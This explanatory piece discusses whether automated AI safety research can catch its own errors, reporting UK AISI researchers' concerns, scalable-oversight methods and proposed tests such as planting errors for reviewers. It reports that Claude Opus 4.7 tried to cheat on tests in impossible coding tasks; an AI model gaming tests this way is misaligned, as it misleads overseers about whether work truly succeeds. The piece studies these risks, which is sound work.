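Science has made progress even though its reviewers miss most errors. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea because of an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Researchers might also discover that a claim about AI safety is false when they test it or try to build on it. AI systems could do much of that testing, and OpenAI hopes that automated research will help make AI safe.

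The UK AISI researchers accept that repeated testing has often corrected scientists' mistakes, but point out that it has worked well in physics, where ideas are fairly easy to test, and less well in psychology, where testing them is harder. Research that makes AI more capable also gets quick and clear feedback, because developers can train a model and measure how well it performs.

A mistaken safety assessment may not be discovered until developers have released a dangerous AI. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without hurting anyone, but a sufficiently capable AI might do irreversible harm before anyone could correct the assessment. Some oversight methods also detect mistakes only after the harm is done. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that can keep the rate of harmful actions near a chosen target, but it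 requires observing whether each action did harm.

This argument is weaker if dangerous systems give warning, as today's models often do. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* acknowledges that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, and its failures are visible while they are still harmless, developers may be able to learn from them. The UK AISI researchers doubt that this will continue once AI systems are more capable than the people studying them, and testing weaker systems can't settle the question.

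They suggest practising on questions with known answers. For example, people could judge work in a subject they do not understand with help from AI, and experts in that subject could then mark their judgements. Another team could plant errors in a collection of research papers to see which errors reviewers miss.

They also propose having an AI periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check. A second AI would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and the developers would train the first AI to write studies that make those predictions more accurate. This would test whether the new studies capture the original conclusions, but not whether those conclusions were right. If all the original studies relied on a false theory, the new studies could repeat the mistake and still get a perfect score.
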